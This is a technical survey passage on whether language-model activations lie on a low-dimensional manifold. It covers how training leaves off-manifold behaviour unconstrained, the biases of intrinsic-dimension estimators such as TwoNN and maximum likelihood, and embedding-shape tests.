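# The manifold hypothesis for neural network activations, and how reliably networks behave off the manifold

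## Activations, manifolds and what training leaves unfixed

The manifold hypothesis for neural network activations is the claim that the vectors a trained network computes internally lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The idea comes from an older hypothesis about data such as photographs and recorded speech. It now matters in practice because researchers study and control language models by editing their internal vectors, and an edited vector can land far from anything the network computes on its own. One cannot infer from the manifold's existence alone whether the rest of the network will behave sensibly or wildly when given such a vector.

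### Activations and the space they sit in

A neural network is a chain of layers, each a function that takes a vector of numbers and returns another. The network's weights determine these functions. They start out random, and training adjusts them. An *activation* is the vector a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate activation for each token at each layer, so a 1,000-token document has 32,000 activations in a 32-layer model.

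Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs the *residual stream*. Because layers only add, a layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Attention layers also copy information between tokens, so the activation at the last word of a page can depend on the whole page.

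The number of coordinates in an activation is its *ambient dimension*, $d$. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies two of Meta's Llama language models, where $d$ is 2,048 and 4,096. In the largest models, $d$ reaches the tens of thousands.

A *manifold* is a set that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points. *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023) defines it more exactly as a set in which every point has a neighbourhood that a smooth map with a smooth inverse takes to a patch of $k$-dimensional space. The number $k$ is the *intrinsic dimension*.

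The circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ in the plane has ambient dimension 2 and intrinsic dimension 1, since a single angle specifies any point on it. At the point (1, 0), the *tangent* direction, which runs along the circle, is vertical, and the *normal* direction, which is perpendicular to the circle, is horizontal. A vertical step of 0.1 from there ends at a distance of about 1.005 from the centre, or 0.005 from the circle. A horizontal step of 0.1 outwards ends 0.1 from the circle. At (0, 1), the tangent direction is horizontal and the normal direction is vertical, so the directions that lead off a curved manifold vary from point to point.

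Each point on a $k$-dimensional manifold in $d$-dimensional space has $k$ tangent and $d-k$ normal directions. If, for illustration, activations in a 4,096-dimensional stream had an intrinsic dimension of 20, an average of 99.5% of a random step's squared length would lie in the normal directions, which lead off the manifold. A straight line between two points on the manifold can also leave it. For example, the unit circle contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but their midpoint is the circle's centre, which is farther from the circle than any other point inside it.

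### One hypothesis about data and another about activations

The manifold hypothesis was originally about data. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, but nearly every point in that space looks like static. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) cites speech sounds and images of a solid object under changing light and camera position as examples, and attributes their low dimension to physical constraints. For a given object, a few numbers describing the light and the camera determine every pixel.

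Meila and Zhang give a cleaner example, the ethanol molecule. Its nine atoms have three coordinates each, so a configuration is a point in 27 dimensions. But two of its groups rotate around the middle one, and 50,000 configurations yield a torus, a two-dimensional surface whose coordinates are the two angles of rotation. Most points on the straight line between two configurations are shapes the molecule cannot take.

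The evidence for images is cruder. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, looked for the directions in which two standard image sets vary most. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 86 of 784 directions account for 90% of the variance. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 98 of 3,072 directions do. This shows that the data are concentrated near a flat subspace, which is a weaker finding than a curved manifold, and the remaining 10% of the variance may matter to a classifier.

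The claim about activations is separate, and papers often just assume it. *MANCE* (2026), which presents a method for deleting a concept from a model's activations, explicitly assumes that activations from natural inputs occupy a lower-dimensional region shaped by both the network and the data.

The manifold hypothesis for activations does not follow from the one for data. If the inputs lie on a $k$-dimensional surface and the layers are smooth functions, then the activations are the image of that surface and have at most $k$ dimensions. This is a real constraint for an image classifier, but the image of a manifold need not be a manifold. For example, a smooth map can bend a circle into a figure eight, which does not look like a piece of line at the crossing. Real data also lie only *near* their surface, and a layer that magnifies the small deviations gives the activations extra dimensions.

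The derivation fails at its first step for text, because prompts are sequences of discrete tokens and there is no smooth surface of inputs for the layers to transform. A language model's natural activations (those it computes on ordinary text, without intervention) are separate points, so saying that they lie on a manifold means that some smooth surface describes them well. Even if text has an effective dimension, an activation late in a long document may depend on thousands of tokens, and documents may vary in $d$ or more independent ways. The activation hypothesis can still hold if the data hypothesis fails, since a network that sorts rich data into ten classes may well compress it to a few dimensions.

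So activations have to be measured separately, and the manifold hypothesis may have to be weakened for them. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that embeddings lie near a manifold, or a small union of manifolds, within each small neighbourhood of related meanings, because earlier tests had found evidence against a single smooth manifold. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) instead studies the part of an activation that carries one feature, such as the day of the week. That part may trace a loop while the whole activation, a sum of many such parts, varies in many dimensions.

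### Ways of editing an activation

Four terms from interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, recur from here on. *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write it as

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v,$$

where $F$ computes the activation at token $s_i$ from that token and the activations before it, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. A common choice of $v$ is the mean activation over prompts that show some trait, minus the mean over prompts that don't.

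*Activation patching* replaces all or part of an activation with values from another run to see what those values cause. Conclusions from patching assume that the patched state is realistic for the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that researchers often don't test this assumption.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the view that an activation is a sparse sum of concept directions, $h=\sum_j a_j c_j$, with few terms, positive coefficients $a_j$ and nearly perpendicular directions $c_j$. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the activation for "Paris" might combine directions for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of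 this kind, using a few vectors from a long learned list. Each sum only approximates the original activation, so putting it back into the model is also an edit.

### Four things "off the manifold" can mean

Papers on these methods all speak of going off the manifold, and they mean at least four things by it.

1. *An input unlike real data.* Here the manifold is in the space of inputs. Melamed and colleagues study inputs pushed perpendicular to the subspace that holds the data, a push that takes them further from the real examples of every class.
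2. *An activation no input can produce.* Prompts of limited length are finite in number, so they reach only finitely many points of the $d$-dimensional space. Mishra and colleagues prove, for transformers built from suitably smooth functions, that a steered activation almost surely coincides with none of them.
3. *An activation of low density.* Luo and colleagues train a generative model on one billion residual-stream activations to learn their distribution. A vector is off the manifold, in this sense, when it sits where natural activations are rare.
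4. *An activation unlike those seen in training.* The comparison is with the activations that later layers received while their weights were still changing.

Reachability is the strictest test and, for most purposes, the least useful. Adding a millionth to one coordinate of a natural activation almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, yet the later layers will respond almost identically. The theorem doesn't show how unusual a steered state is, only whether some prompt could reproduce it exactly, which matters for judging whether an attack by steering is also available to someone who can only write prompts.

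Conversely, a prompt of random characters produces an activation that is reachable by construction but may be very improbable. An activation's probability density also depends on which text is sampled. An activation from tax software may be rare among web pages but common in a collection of code, and the network may have trained on both. Even the set of activations seen in training is not sharply defined, because the early layers change during training and the later layers therefore receive different vectors at the start than at the end.

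The argument below is about activations unlike those seen in training. It applies under the other meanings only where they cover the same vectors.

### Why training leaves off-manifold behaviour open

Training repeatedly runs the network on batches of examples, scores its outputs with a loss function, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If we split the network at some layer, the part after the split is a function $g$ from activations to outputs.

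The training loss depends on $g$ only through its values at the activations that the earlier layers produce on the training data. Any function $g'$ that agrees with $g$ at those activations has the same loss, however much the two differ elsewhere. If the weights can be changed continuously from $g$ to $g'$ without changing any output on the training data, the gradient along that path is zero, so gradient descent never moves along it. The behavior of $g$ at other activations must then come from other sources, such as the random starting weights or side effects of fitting the activations that did occur.

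Two coordinates are enough to see this happen. Suppose every activation in training lies on the line $x_2=0$, the next layer computes $f=x_1+c\,x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1$. With squared error, averaging over the data,

$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1+c\,x_2-x_1)^2\big]=0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=\mathbb{E}\big[2(f-x_1)\,x_2\big]=0,$$

for every value of $c$. The gradient would vanish even if the layer were making errors, because it contains the factor $x_2$, which is zero on every example. So $c$ keeps its starting value. At (1, 0) the output is 1 regardless, but at (1, 1) it is $1+c$. Two training runs that began with $c=0.5$ and $c=-3$ agree on all the data and give 1.5 and −2 at (1, 1).

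The same thing happens in larger models. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that in linear models, every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can only move the weights within the span of those inputs. As a result, if training fits the data perfectly, the final weights are the ones closest to the starting weights among all those that fit perfectly.

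Melamed and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons (units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise), trained on data in a subspace that misses $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions. The part of each neuron's weights perpendicular to the data stays at its random starting value, exactly as $c$ does, and together these parts give the output a gradient perpendicular to the data. At a data point where $k$ neurons are active, this gradient has length at least $\sqrt{k\ell/2md}$, with high probability. With half the neurons active and half the dimensions missing, the bound is about 0.35. A data point in this setting may have length around $\sqrt{d}$, and the outputs that matter are far smaller than that, so a fairly short step off the subspace can change the answer.

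The flat line makes the problem look simpler than it is. If the activations are instead spread evenly around the unit circle, with the same target $x_1$ and a layer that computes $a\,x_1+c\,x_2$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12\big((a-1)^2+c^2\big)$. Its only minimum is $a=1$, $c=0$, so training fixes both linear coefficients, because the circle spans the plane. But a layer able to compute squares could add the term $b\,(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)$, which is zero everywhere on the circle. The loss then doesn't constrain $b$, just as it didn't constrain $c$ on the line, yet $b$ changes the output off the circle, which at (2, 0) is $2+3b$. With the curved manifold, the unconstrained terms are nonlinear instead of linear. Mackey and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for smooth functions, while Melamed and colleagues leave the behaviour of *trained* networks on curved manifolds as an open problem.

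### What could pin it down

Weight decay, a standard addition to training, penalises large weights. In the two-coordinate case it adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}c^2$ to the loss. Each training step of size $\eta$ then multiplies $c$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so that after $T$ steps

$$c_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T c_0.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, $c$ falls to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps and is nearly zero after 10,000. The output at (1, 1) approaches 1. Melamed and colleagues find the same factor in their bound for the ReLU network, and *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives a very similar one for networks of several linear layers.

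Starting from smaller weights helps because the parts of them that training leaves unchanged are also smaller. When Melamed and colleagues shrank the starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, it took a larger push perpendicular to the data to change the network's answer, while pushes within the data subspace worked about as well as before.

The other remedy is noise. Let $x_2$ be a small random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of $x_1$. Then $L(c)=c^2\sigma^2$, the gradient is $2c\sigma^2$, and $c$ shrinks towards zero without any weight decay, though this can be very slow. At $\eta=0.01$, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ halves $c$ in about 3,500 steps, and noise with $\sigma=0.01$ takes about 350,000. A toy classifier in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) behaves the same way. Its loss is flat along most directions in weight space when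 the samples have no noise, and adding noise gives those directions a slight curvature that shrinks with $\sigma^2$.

Weight decay pulls $c$ to zero even if zero is the wrong value, whereas variation in $x_2$ fits $c$ to how the correct output depends on $x_2$. If the correct output were $x_1+3x_2$, this variation would draw $c$ to 3. In a nonlinear layer, the variation constrains the function only over the range of $x_2$ it covers. If the layer had an extra term $q\max(0,\,x_2-1)$, noise that never carried $x_2$ past 1 would leave $q$ at its initial value.

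Real networks rarely have a weight like $c$ that matters only off the manifold. The same weights handle every input, so fitting the data constrains behaviour elsewhere to some degree. Mackey and colleagues therefore caution that off-manifold behaviour is not arbitrary in practice, because regularisation (such as weight decay) and the limited range of functions a given network can express both shape it. They add that guarantees about the resulting behaviour are hard to obtain.

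### Arbitrary behaviour or learned correction

This leaves two rival expectations about behaviour off the manifold. The first is that it is arbitrary. It would then reflect starting weights and side effects of fitting, it might differ between two training runs that agree on all real text, and there would be no particular reason for it to make sense. The second is that the later layers have learned to correct displaced activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these layers move such activations back towards regions that yield coherent text. The noise calculation gives a reason why training would produce this correction. If activations regularly stray a little during training, the loss is lower when the later layers treat a displaced activation much like its neighbours on the manifold.

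Setting $c=0$ is not enough to correct the activation. A layer with $c=0$ ignores $x_2$, but in a transformer $x_2$ stays in the residual stream, where any later layer may respond to it. To return the activation to the manifold, some layer has to add $-x_2$. Weight decay alone gives no reason to expect such a layer, because it only shrinks weights. Elhage and colleagues did see hints of neurons and attention heads that delete what earlier layers wrote, and suggested that they free up room in the stream.

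Both expectations could also hold, at different distances from the manifold. Noise constrains the later layers only at the distances it reaches, so a network might reliably undo small displacements but respond arbitrarily to large ones.

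## Estimating how many dimensions activations occupy

How unusual an edited activation is depends on how many dimensions natural activations occupy. The earlier estimate that 99.5% of a random step's squared length leads off the manifold assumed an intrinsic dimension of 20. If the dimension were 2,000, about half of the squared length would stay within directions that ordinary text already uses. Researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension from a sample of activations because it can't be determined directly from a model's weights, and their methods can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even on shapes as simple as a circle.

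### Counting directions of variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and gives a variance $\lambda_i$ for each. The *participation ratio* turns these variances into a count:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is 10. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in both coordinates, so their participation ratio is 2, although the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. This gap can be arbitrarily large. The closed curve $(\cos t,\sin t,\cos 2t,\sin 2t,\dots,\cos 50t,\sin 50t)$ has the same variance in all 100 coordinates and a participation ratio of 100, but a single number $t$ locates every point on it.

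The participation ratio can also be too low. A cloud with variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 19 others varies in 20 independent directions, but its participation ratio is about 1.4.

The participation ratio is arguably the more relevant dimension count for a linear layer, where what matters is which directions the data span. Training on the circle determined both linear coefficients because the circle spans both directions of the plane. But the participation ratio doesn't measure the dimension of a curved manifold.

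### Counting by distances to neighbours

Nonlinear estimators use the fact that on a $k$-dimensional surface, the number of sample points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^k$. Doubling $r$ doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a two-dimensional sheet. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the most widely used of these estimators. TwoNN needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

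Suppose that near some point the sample falls at random with constant density, and hold $r_2$ fixed. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the $k$-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. The smaller ball of radius $s\,r_2$ takes up a fraction $s^k$ of that volume, so $r_1$ is below $s\,r_2$ with probability $s^k$. Now let $\mu=r_2/r_1$. This ratio exceeds $x$ exactly when $r_1<r_2/x$, which has probability $x^{-k}$. So the distribution of $\mu$ is

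$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-k},\qquad \mu\ge 1.$$

The density has dropped out, and so has the unit of distance. Half of the ratios lie above the median, so $\mu_{\text{med}}^{-k}=\tfrac12$ and

$$k=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln \mu_{\text{med}}}.$$

A median ratio of 1.10 gives a dimension of about 7, 1.035 gives about 20, and 1.007 gives about 100. The higher the dimension, the more a small error in the median changes the estimate. Moving the median from 1.035 to 1.030 raises the estimate from 20 to 23, and moving it to 1.040 lowers it to 18.

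In practice, researchers use all the ratios instead of only the median. The average of $\ln\mu$ is $1/k$, so one version of the estimator divides the number of points by the sum of $\ln\mu$. Another plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, which should give a straight line through the origin with slope $k$. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* repeats the original advice to drop the highest ratios before fitting this line. The plot can also show when no single slope describes the data. In *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution*, the points for one protein family form a curve because the distance measure used there can't exceed 1.

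The *maximum-likelihood estimator*, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, extends the same reasoning to $m$ neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it as

$$\hat k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\ln\frac{T_m(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $T_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th neighbour. Given $T_m$, the nearer neighbours fall evenly through the ball of that radius, and each logarithm again averages $1/k$. With $m=2$ this uses the same single ratio per point as TwoNN. A larger $m$ averages out more of the chance variation, but it brings in points that are further away, where the surface may have curved or the density changed.

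A third estimator, Gride, makes the choice of scale explicit. It uses the ratio of distances to the $2j$-th and $j$-th neighbours, and the user raises $j$ to look for a range where the estimate stays flat. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) explains that this search is needed because noise hides the manifold's dimension at small scales and curvature can distort the estimate at large ones.

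Chance variation is a minor problem for all three. With 1,800 independent ratios, TwoNN has a standard error of about 2.4%, or half a dimension when $k$ is 20. Its large errors usually occur because neighbouring points aren't scattered at random with constant density on a $k$-dimensional surface. The formulas return a number whether or not the points lie on a manifold.

### The rise and fall across layers

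In 2019, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in image classifiers and found that it rises through the early layers and then falls towards the output. Later papers call this profile the hunchback. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) cites values of 13 to 24 at those classifiers' outputs and reports a similar early rise in transformers trained on proteins or images.

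The estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in their three protein models, with larger models peaking higher. It then settled between 5 and 7 for much of the depth of all three, even though the ambient dimension ranged from 480 in the smallest model to 2,560 in the largest. In the image transformers, it peaked at 25 to 32 and dropped to about 22, then rose to a second, shallower peak in the two larger models. Each data point is an average over all the tokens of one protein or image. An average of points on a curved manifold can lie off it, like the midpoint of two points on a circle, so these estimates describe the set of averages and might differ for the activations themselves.

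Cheng and colleagues avoided this by taking only the activation at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole text. They ran 20-token sequences from Bookcorpus, the Pile and WikiText through five language models, each with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 coordinates, and applied Gride to 10,000 sequences at a time. The estimated dimensions were on the order of ten. The main peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 in four of the models and around layer 17 in OPT.

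As a control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. The estimates then stayed low throughout the network. For a second control, they used published checkpoints from throughout the training of the model Pythia. The peak was absent at the start and grew as training went on.

In the first control, shuffling the words lowered the estimate, even though a list of random words is less constrained than a sentence. If the estimate reflected only the variety of the input, it should have risen. The peak therefore probably comes from what a trained model computes about coherent text, such as grammatical and semantic relations that a random list lacks.

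More recent measurements cover more models and find similar magnitudes. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated the dimension of last-token activations on multiple-choice prompts in 28 open-weight models. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, while the activations had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The hump across layers was clear in the vectors that the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. The estimates changed more gradually in the stream itself, so two studies of the same model can report different profiles if they record different vectors.

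Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, recorded every token position in passages from WikiText-103's validation set, about 1,800 activations per layer. The estimates peaked in the middle layers of all six models:

| Model | Ambient dimension | TwoNN peak | Maximum-likelihood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
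| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The ambient dimension grows by a factor of 2.7 down the table, while the peak TwoNN estimate barely changes. Mabrok takes this as confirmation that the activations have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. The two estimators differ by 20 to 40% on the same data, so neither column can be read as an exact count.

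### How much depends on the sample

A dimension estimate depends on which activations are sampled, and the studies above sampled very different ones. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded the last token's activation at each step while models generated answers. Their estimates fell with depth, often to below ten, with no peak in the middle layers. As they expanded the sample from one type of exam question to thirteen, the estimates rose, faster in some models than in others.

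This is expected if each kind of question adds its own forms of variation. It also means that an estimate from encyclopedia passages or exam questions can't be applied to everything a model processes. The activations that later layers received in training surely vary more than any of these samples.

Estimates are very different when the inputs are random tokens rather than real text. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, passed tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary through two models and calculated a dimension from the spectrum of variances. In BERT-base, which has 768 coordinates, the dimension fell from about 380 to 120 over the layers. In a small DeepSeek model with 1,536 coordinates, it fell from about 1,200 to 200 in the early layers, then rose to about 500 by the end.

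Hadfield changed both the input and the estimator. Either change could account for the gap between 20 and several hundred, and we can't tell which did. Counts based on variance can far exceed the intrinsic dimension, as they do for the closed curve in 100 coordinates.

### Can the dimension really rise?

Researchers have long known that nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions. The usual defence is that the estimates are lower bounds, and that comparisons between layers still hold if the errors are similar across layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that this defence fails because the estimates rise in the early layers, where the true dimension cannot rise.

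The argument uses a definition of dimension at a single point $x$. The dimension at $x$ is $k$ if the probability that a random activation falls within distance $r$ of $x$ shrinks like $r^k$ as $r$ goes to zero. Suppose a layer $f$ is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor $L$. Then $f$ sends every activation within $r/L$ of $x$ to a point within $r$ of $f(x)$. The probability of landing within $r$ of $f(x)$ is therefore at least the probability of starting within $r/L$ of $x$, which shrinks like $(r/L)^k$. The constant $L$ doesn't affect the exponent, so the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most $k$.

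A Lipschitz layer can lower the dimension of a set of activations but can't raise it, so it can't turn a curve into a sheet. Linear layers, ReLUs and the usual normalisation layers are all Lipschitz, and so is attention as long as its inputs are bounded. Yet nearly every study finds that dimension estimates rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer find the same rise within single categories of images, so a mixture of several manifolds doesn't explain it either.

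For image classifiers, this argument seems to rule out reading the profiles as changes in true dimension. It is weaker for language models, although Schulte and Rügamer apply it to both. The proof requires each activation to be a function of the one before it, but attention makes the last token's activation at the next layer depend on the activations of all the earlier tokens too. Suppose an earlier token's activation varies along one line and the last token's along another. If the next layer adds the two, the last token's activation then varies over a plane, without violating any Lipschitz condition. The theorem does hold for the combined activations of a whole prompt, but none of the language-model studies above estimated their joint dimension.

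Schulte and Rügamer point out a further difficulty with text. Prompts of finite length form a countable set, so their activations have strict dimension zero at every layer. For language models, the dimensions the theorem compares are therefore all zero, and whatever the estimators measure must be a property of the points at the scale of the spacing between them in the sample.

Spacing also affects the estimates for images. If 100 points are scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, neighbours are about 0.01 apart, so the width hardly affects the distances and TwoNN returns roughly 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 1,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN returns roughly 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the estimate rises because the variation across the width has become large enough for the sample to resolve. A rising profile may well reflect real changes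 in geometry like this one, which leave the dimension the same.

This fits what Schulte and Rügamer found when they looked for the cause of the profiles. They used the final token of 10,000 WikiText prompts in versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moves their ratios closer to 1. For example, distances of 1.0 and 1.1 give an estimated dimension of about 7, and adding 1.0 to both raises the estimate to about 14.

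The activations also grew longer from layer to layer, and Schulte and Rügamer name this expansion as a likely driver. It can't be the whole story, since multiplying every activation by the same factor leaves all the ratios unchanged. What the estimates followed closely was an entropy,

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. This entropy is high when many directions carry similar amounts of variance. It rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the dimension estimates did, both in language models and in image models. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest reading the profiles as changes in how widely the variance is spread. Their evidence for this is a resemblance between curves, and they leave a formal connection to future work.

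### Errors in both directions

Schulte and Rügamer tested the estimators on data of known dimension by drawing 5,000 points uniformly from balls of various dimensions. Both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased.

Nearest-neighbour estimates come out too low in high dimensions because the sampled points have no close neighbours. From the centre of a $k$-dimensional ball holding $N$ random points, the nearest point is typically about $N^{-1/k}$ times the ball's radius away. With 5,000 points, this is 1.4% of the radius in 2 dimensions, 65% in 20 and 92% in 100. Most points of a high-dimensional ball also lie close to its surface, so part of the space around them is empty. The number of neighbours within a distance $r$ then grows more slowly than $r^k$, and the second neighbour is further out than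 the derivation assumes. This raises the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's, which lowers the estimated dimension. Collecting more data barely helps, since bringing the nearest neighbour to within a tenth of the radius in 20 dimensions would take about $10^{20}$ points.

One can roughly gauge the size of the effect for a sample like Mabrok's. In a round Gaussian cloud of dimension $k$, the distances from a typical point to the others have a relative spread of about $0.61/\sqrt{k}$. A standard approximation for the two smallest of 1,800 such distances then gives

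$$\hat k_{\text{TwoNN}}\approx 3.5\left(1.63\sqrt{k}-3.4\right).$$

This formula gives an estimate of about 20 when the true dimension is 30, about 45 when it is 100, and about 150 when the cloud fills all 768 coordinates.

Noise instead makes the estimates too high. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of known dimension, placed in a 32-dimensional space with noise of scale 0.05 in every direction. For true dimensions from 1 to 8, the estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times the true value, with an estimate of 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. Adly discarded all the dimension measurements in that project as unreliable.

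Adly blames the small sample, the curvature and the high ambient dimension, but simple arithmetic suggests that noise caused most of the error. If the circle has radius 1, neighbouring points on it are about 0.013 apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates, it separates two points by about 0.4, thirty times as far. The noise then mostly determines which points count as nearest neighbours, and it has 32 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer found that the ambient dimension had little effect on their own test, but their points had no noise to fill the extra coordinates.

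An estimate can also be too high when the data has no noise. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) reports a test with up to 200 points evenly spaced along a helix, a curve of dimension 1, in which the TwoNN estimate diverged to infinity. Away from the ends, each point's two nearest neighbours, one on each side, are equally far away, so $\mu$ is 1 and $\ln\mu$ is zero. The derivation of TwoNN assumes that points fall at random, which would leave uneven gaps along the curve.

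Mordacq and colleagues got the right answer with another method. They connected all the points by the shortest possible network of lines (a minimum spanning tree) and measured how its total length grows with the number of points $n$. On a $k$-dimensional surface, the length grows as $n^{(k-1)/k}$. On a curve, it hardly grows because extra points only divide the same length more finely, so the estimate is $k=1$.

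Sparse, high-dimensional samples make $\mu$ too large, which makes the estimate too low, while noise and even spacing push $\mu$ towards 1, which raises the estimate. Repeated text can also lower the estimate. If two prompts end in the same stock phrase, their activations may nearly coincide, which makes $r_1$ tiny and $\mu$ large. Mabrok's sample seems especially prone to this because it includes every token of each passage, and tokens from one passage share most of their context.

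Checking that the estimate stays flat over a range of scales, as Gride's users do, catches some of these errors in low dimensions. In 2 dimensions, the 64th neighbour is about eight times as far away as the first, and noise much smaller than that range would show up as a change in the estimate. In 20 dimensions, the 64th neighbour is only about 23% further away than the first ($64^{1/20}\approx1.23$). The estimate may look flat over such a narrow range even if it would be quite different at half the distance.

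### What an estimate of 20 leaves open

An estimate of 20 doesn't establish that activations occupy 20 dimensions. A noisy circle gave an estimate of 18.7, although a circle has only one dimension, and a round cloud of about 30 dimensions would give 20 in a sample of 1,800 points. These errors run in opposite directions but don't reliably cancel, and nobody knows how much of the small-scale variation in activations should count as noise.

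Comparisons between estimates are somewhat more reliable, provided the estimator, sample size and kind of text stay the same. The difference Cheng and colleagues found between ordinary and shuffled text must reflect some difference in how the activations are arranged, even if it isn't a difference in dimension. Mordacq and colleagues found that, across 33 image models, lower estimates went with better classification accuracy (rank correlation about −0.8). This doesn't seem to extend to language models. Joshi and colleagues found only a weak and variable relation between accuracy and the last layer's estimate, and it disappeared when they considered only the models that beat the baseline.

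The claim that holds up best is that activations vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. TwoNN returned an estimate of 19 for GPT-2's activations. Its severe underestimation doesn't explain a number that low, because it should have returned something like 150 if the activations filled their 768 dimensions evenly.

However, a low estimate does not rule out small variation in many other directions. Suppose a cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 748. The small directions contribute less than half a percent of a typical squared distance, so TwoNN returns nearly the same number as it would without them. Yet training can respond to variation this small, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, where noise of this size determined the otherwise unconstrained weight, though very slowly. A low estimate therefore doesn't show whether later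 layers have had some training in every direction or none in most of them.

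## Whether the occupied region is really a manifold

Even an exact dimension count would not show whether the region that activations occupy is a manifold. A circle and a figure eight both have dimension 1 at nearly every point, but the figure eight is not a manifold because it crosses itself. This matters for editing activations because each point of a smooth manifold has a single set of tangent directions along which a small edit stays close to natural activations. There is no single set of such directions where the region crosses itself or where pieces of different dimension meet.

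### Counting neighbours around each token

The most direct test of shape concerns token embeddings, the vectors that enter a language model's first layer. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, applied it to every token in the vocabularies of four open models. For each token, the test has four steps:

1. Measure the distance from that token's embedding to every other embedding.
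2. Count the tokens within radius $r$, for a range of values of $r$.
3. Plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$.
4. Look for a statistically significant change of slope.

By the growth rule behind TwoNN, the count $N(r)$ on a $k$-dimensional manifold satisfies

$$\log N(r)=k\log r+\text{constant},$$

which is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. TwoNN pools one ratio from every point, while this test follows a single token over many radii. A significant change of slope ($p<0.001$) counts as evidence against a manifold. In GPT-2, the line for the token "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The line for "¢" bends at a distance of about 3.9, and the line for "$" bends at 3.8 and again at 4.0, though none of these bends is significant at that threshold.

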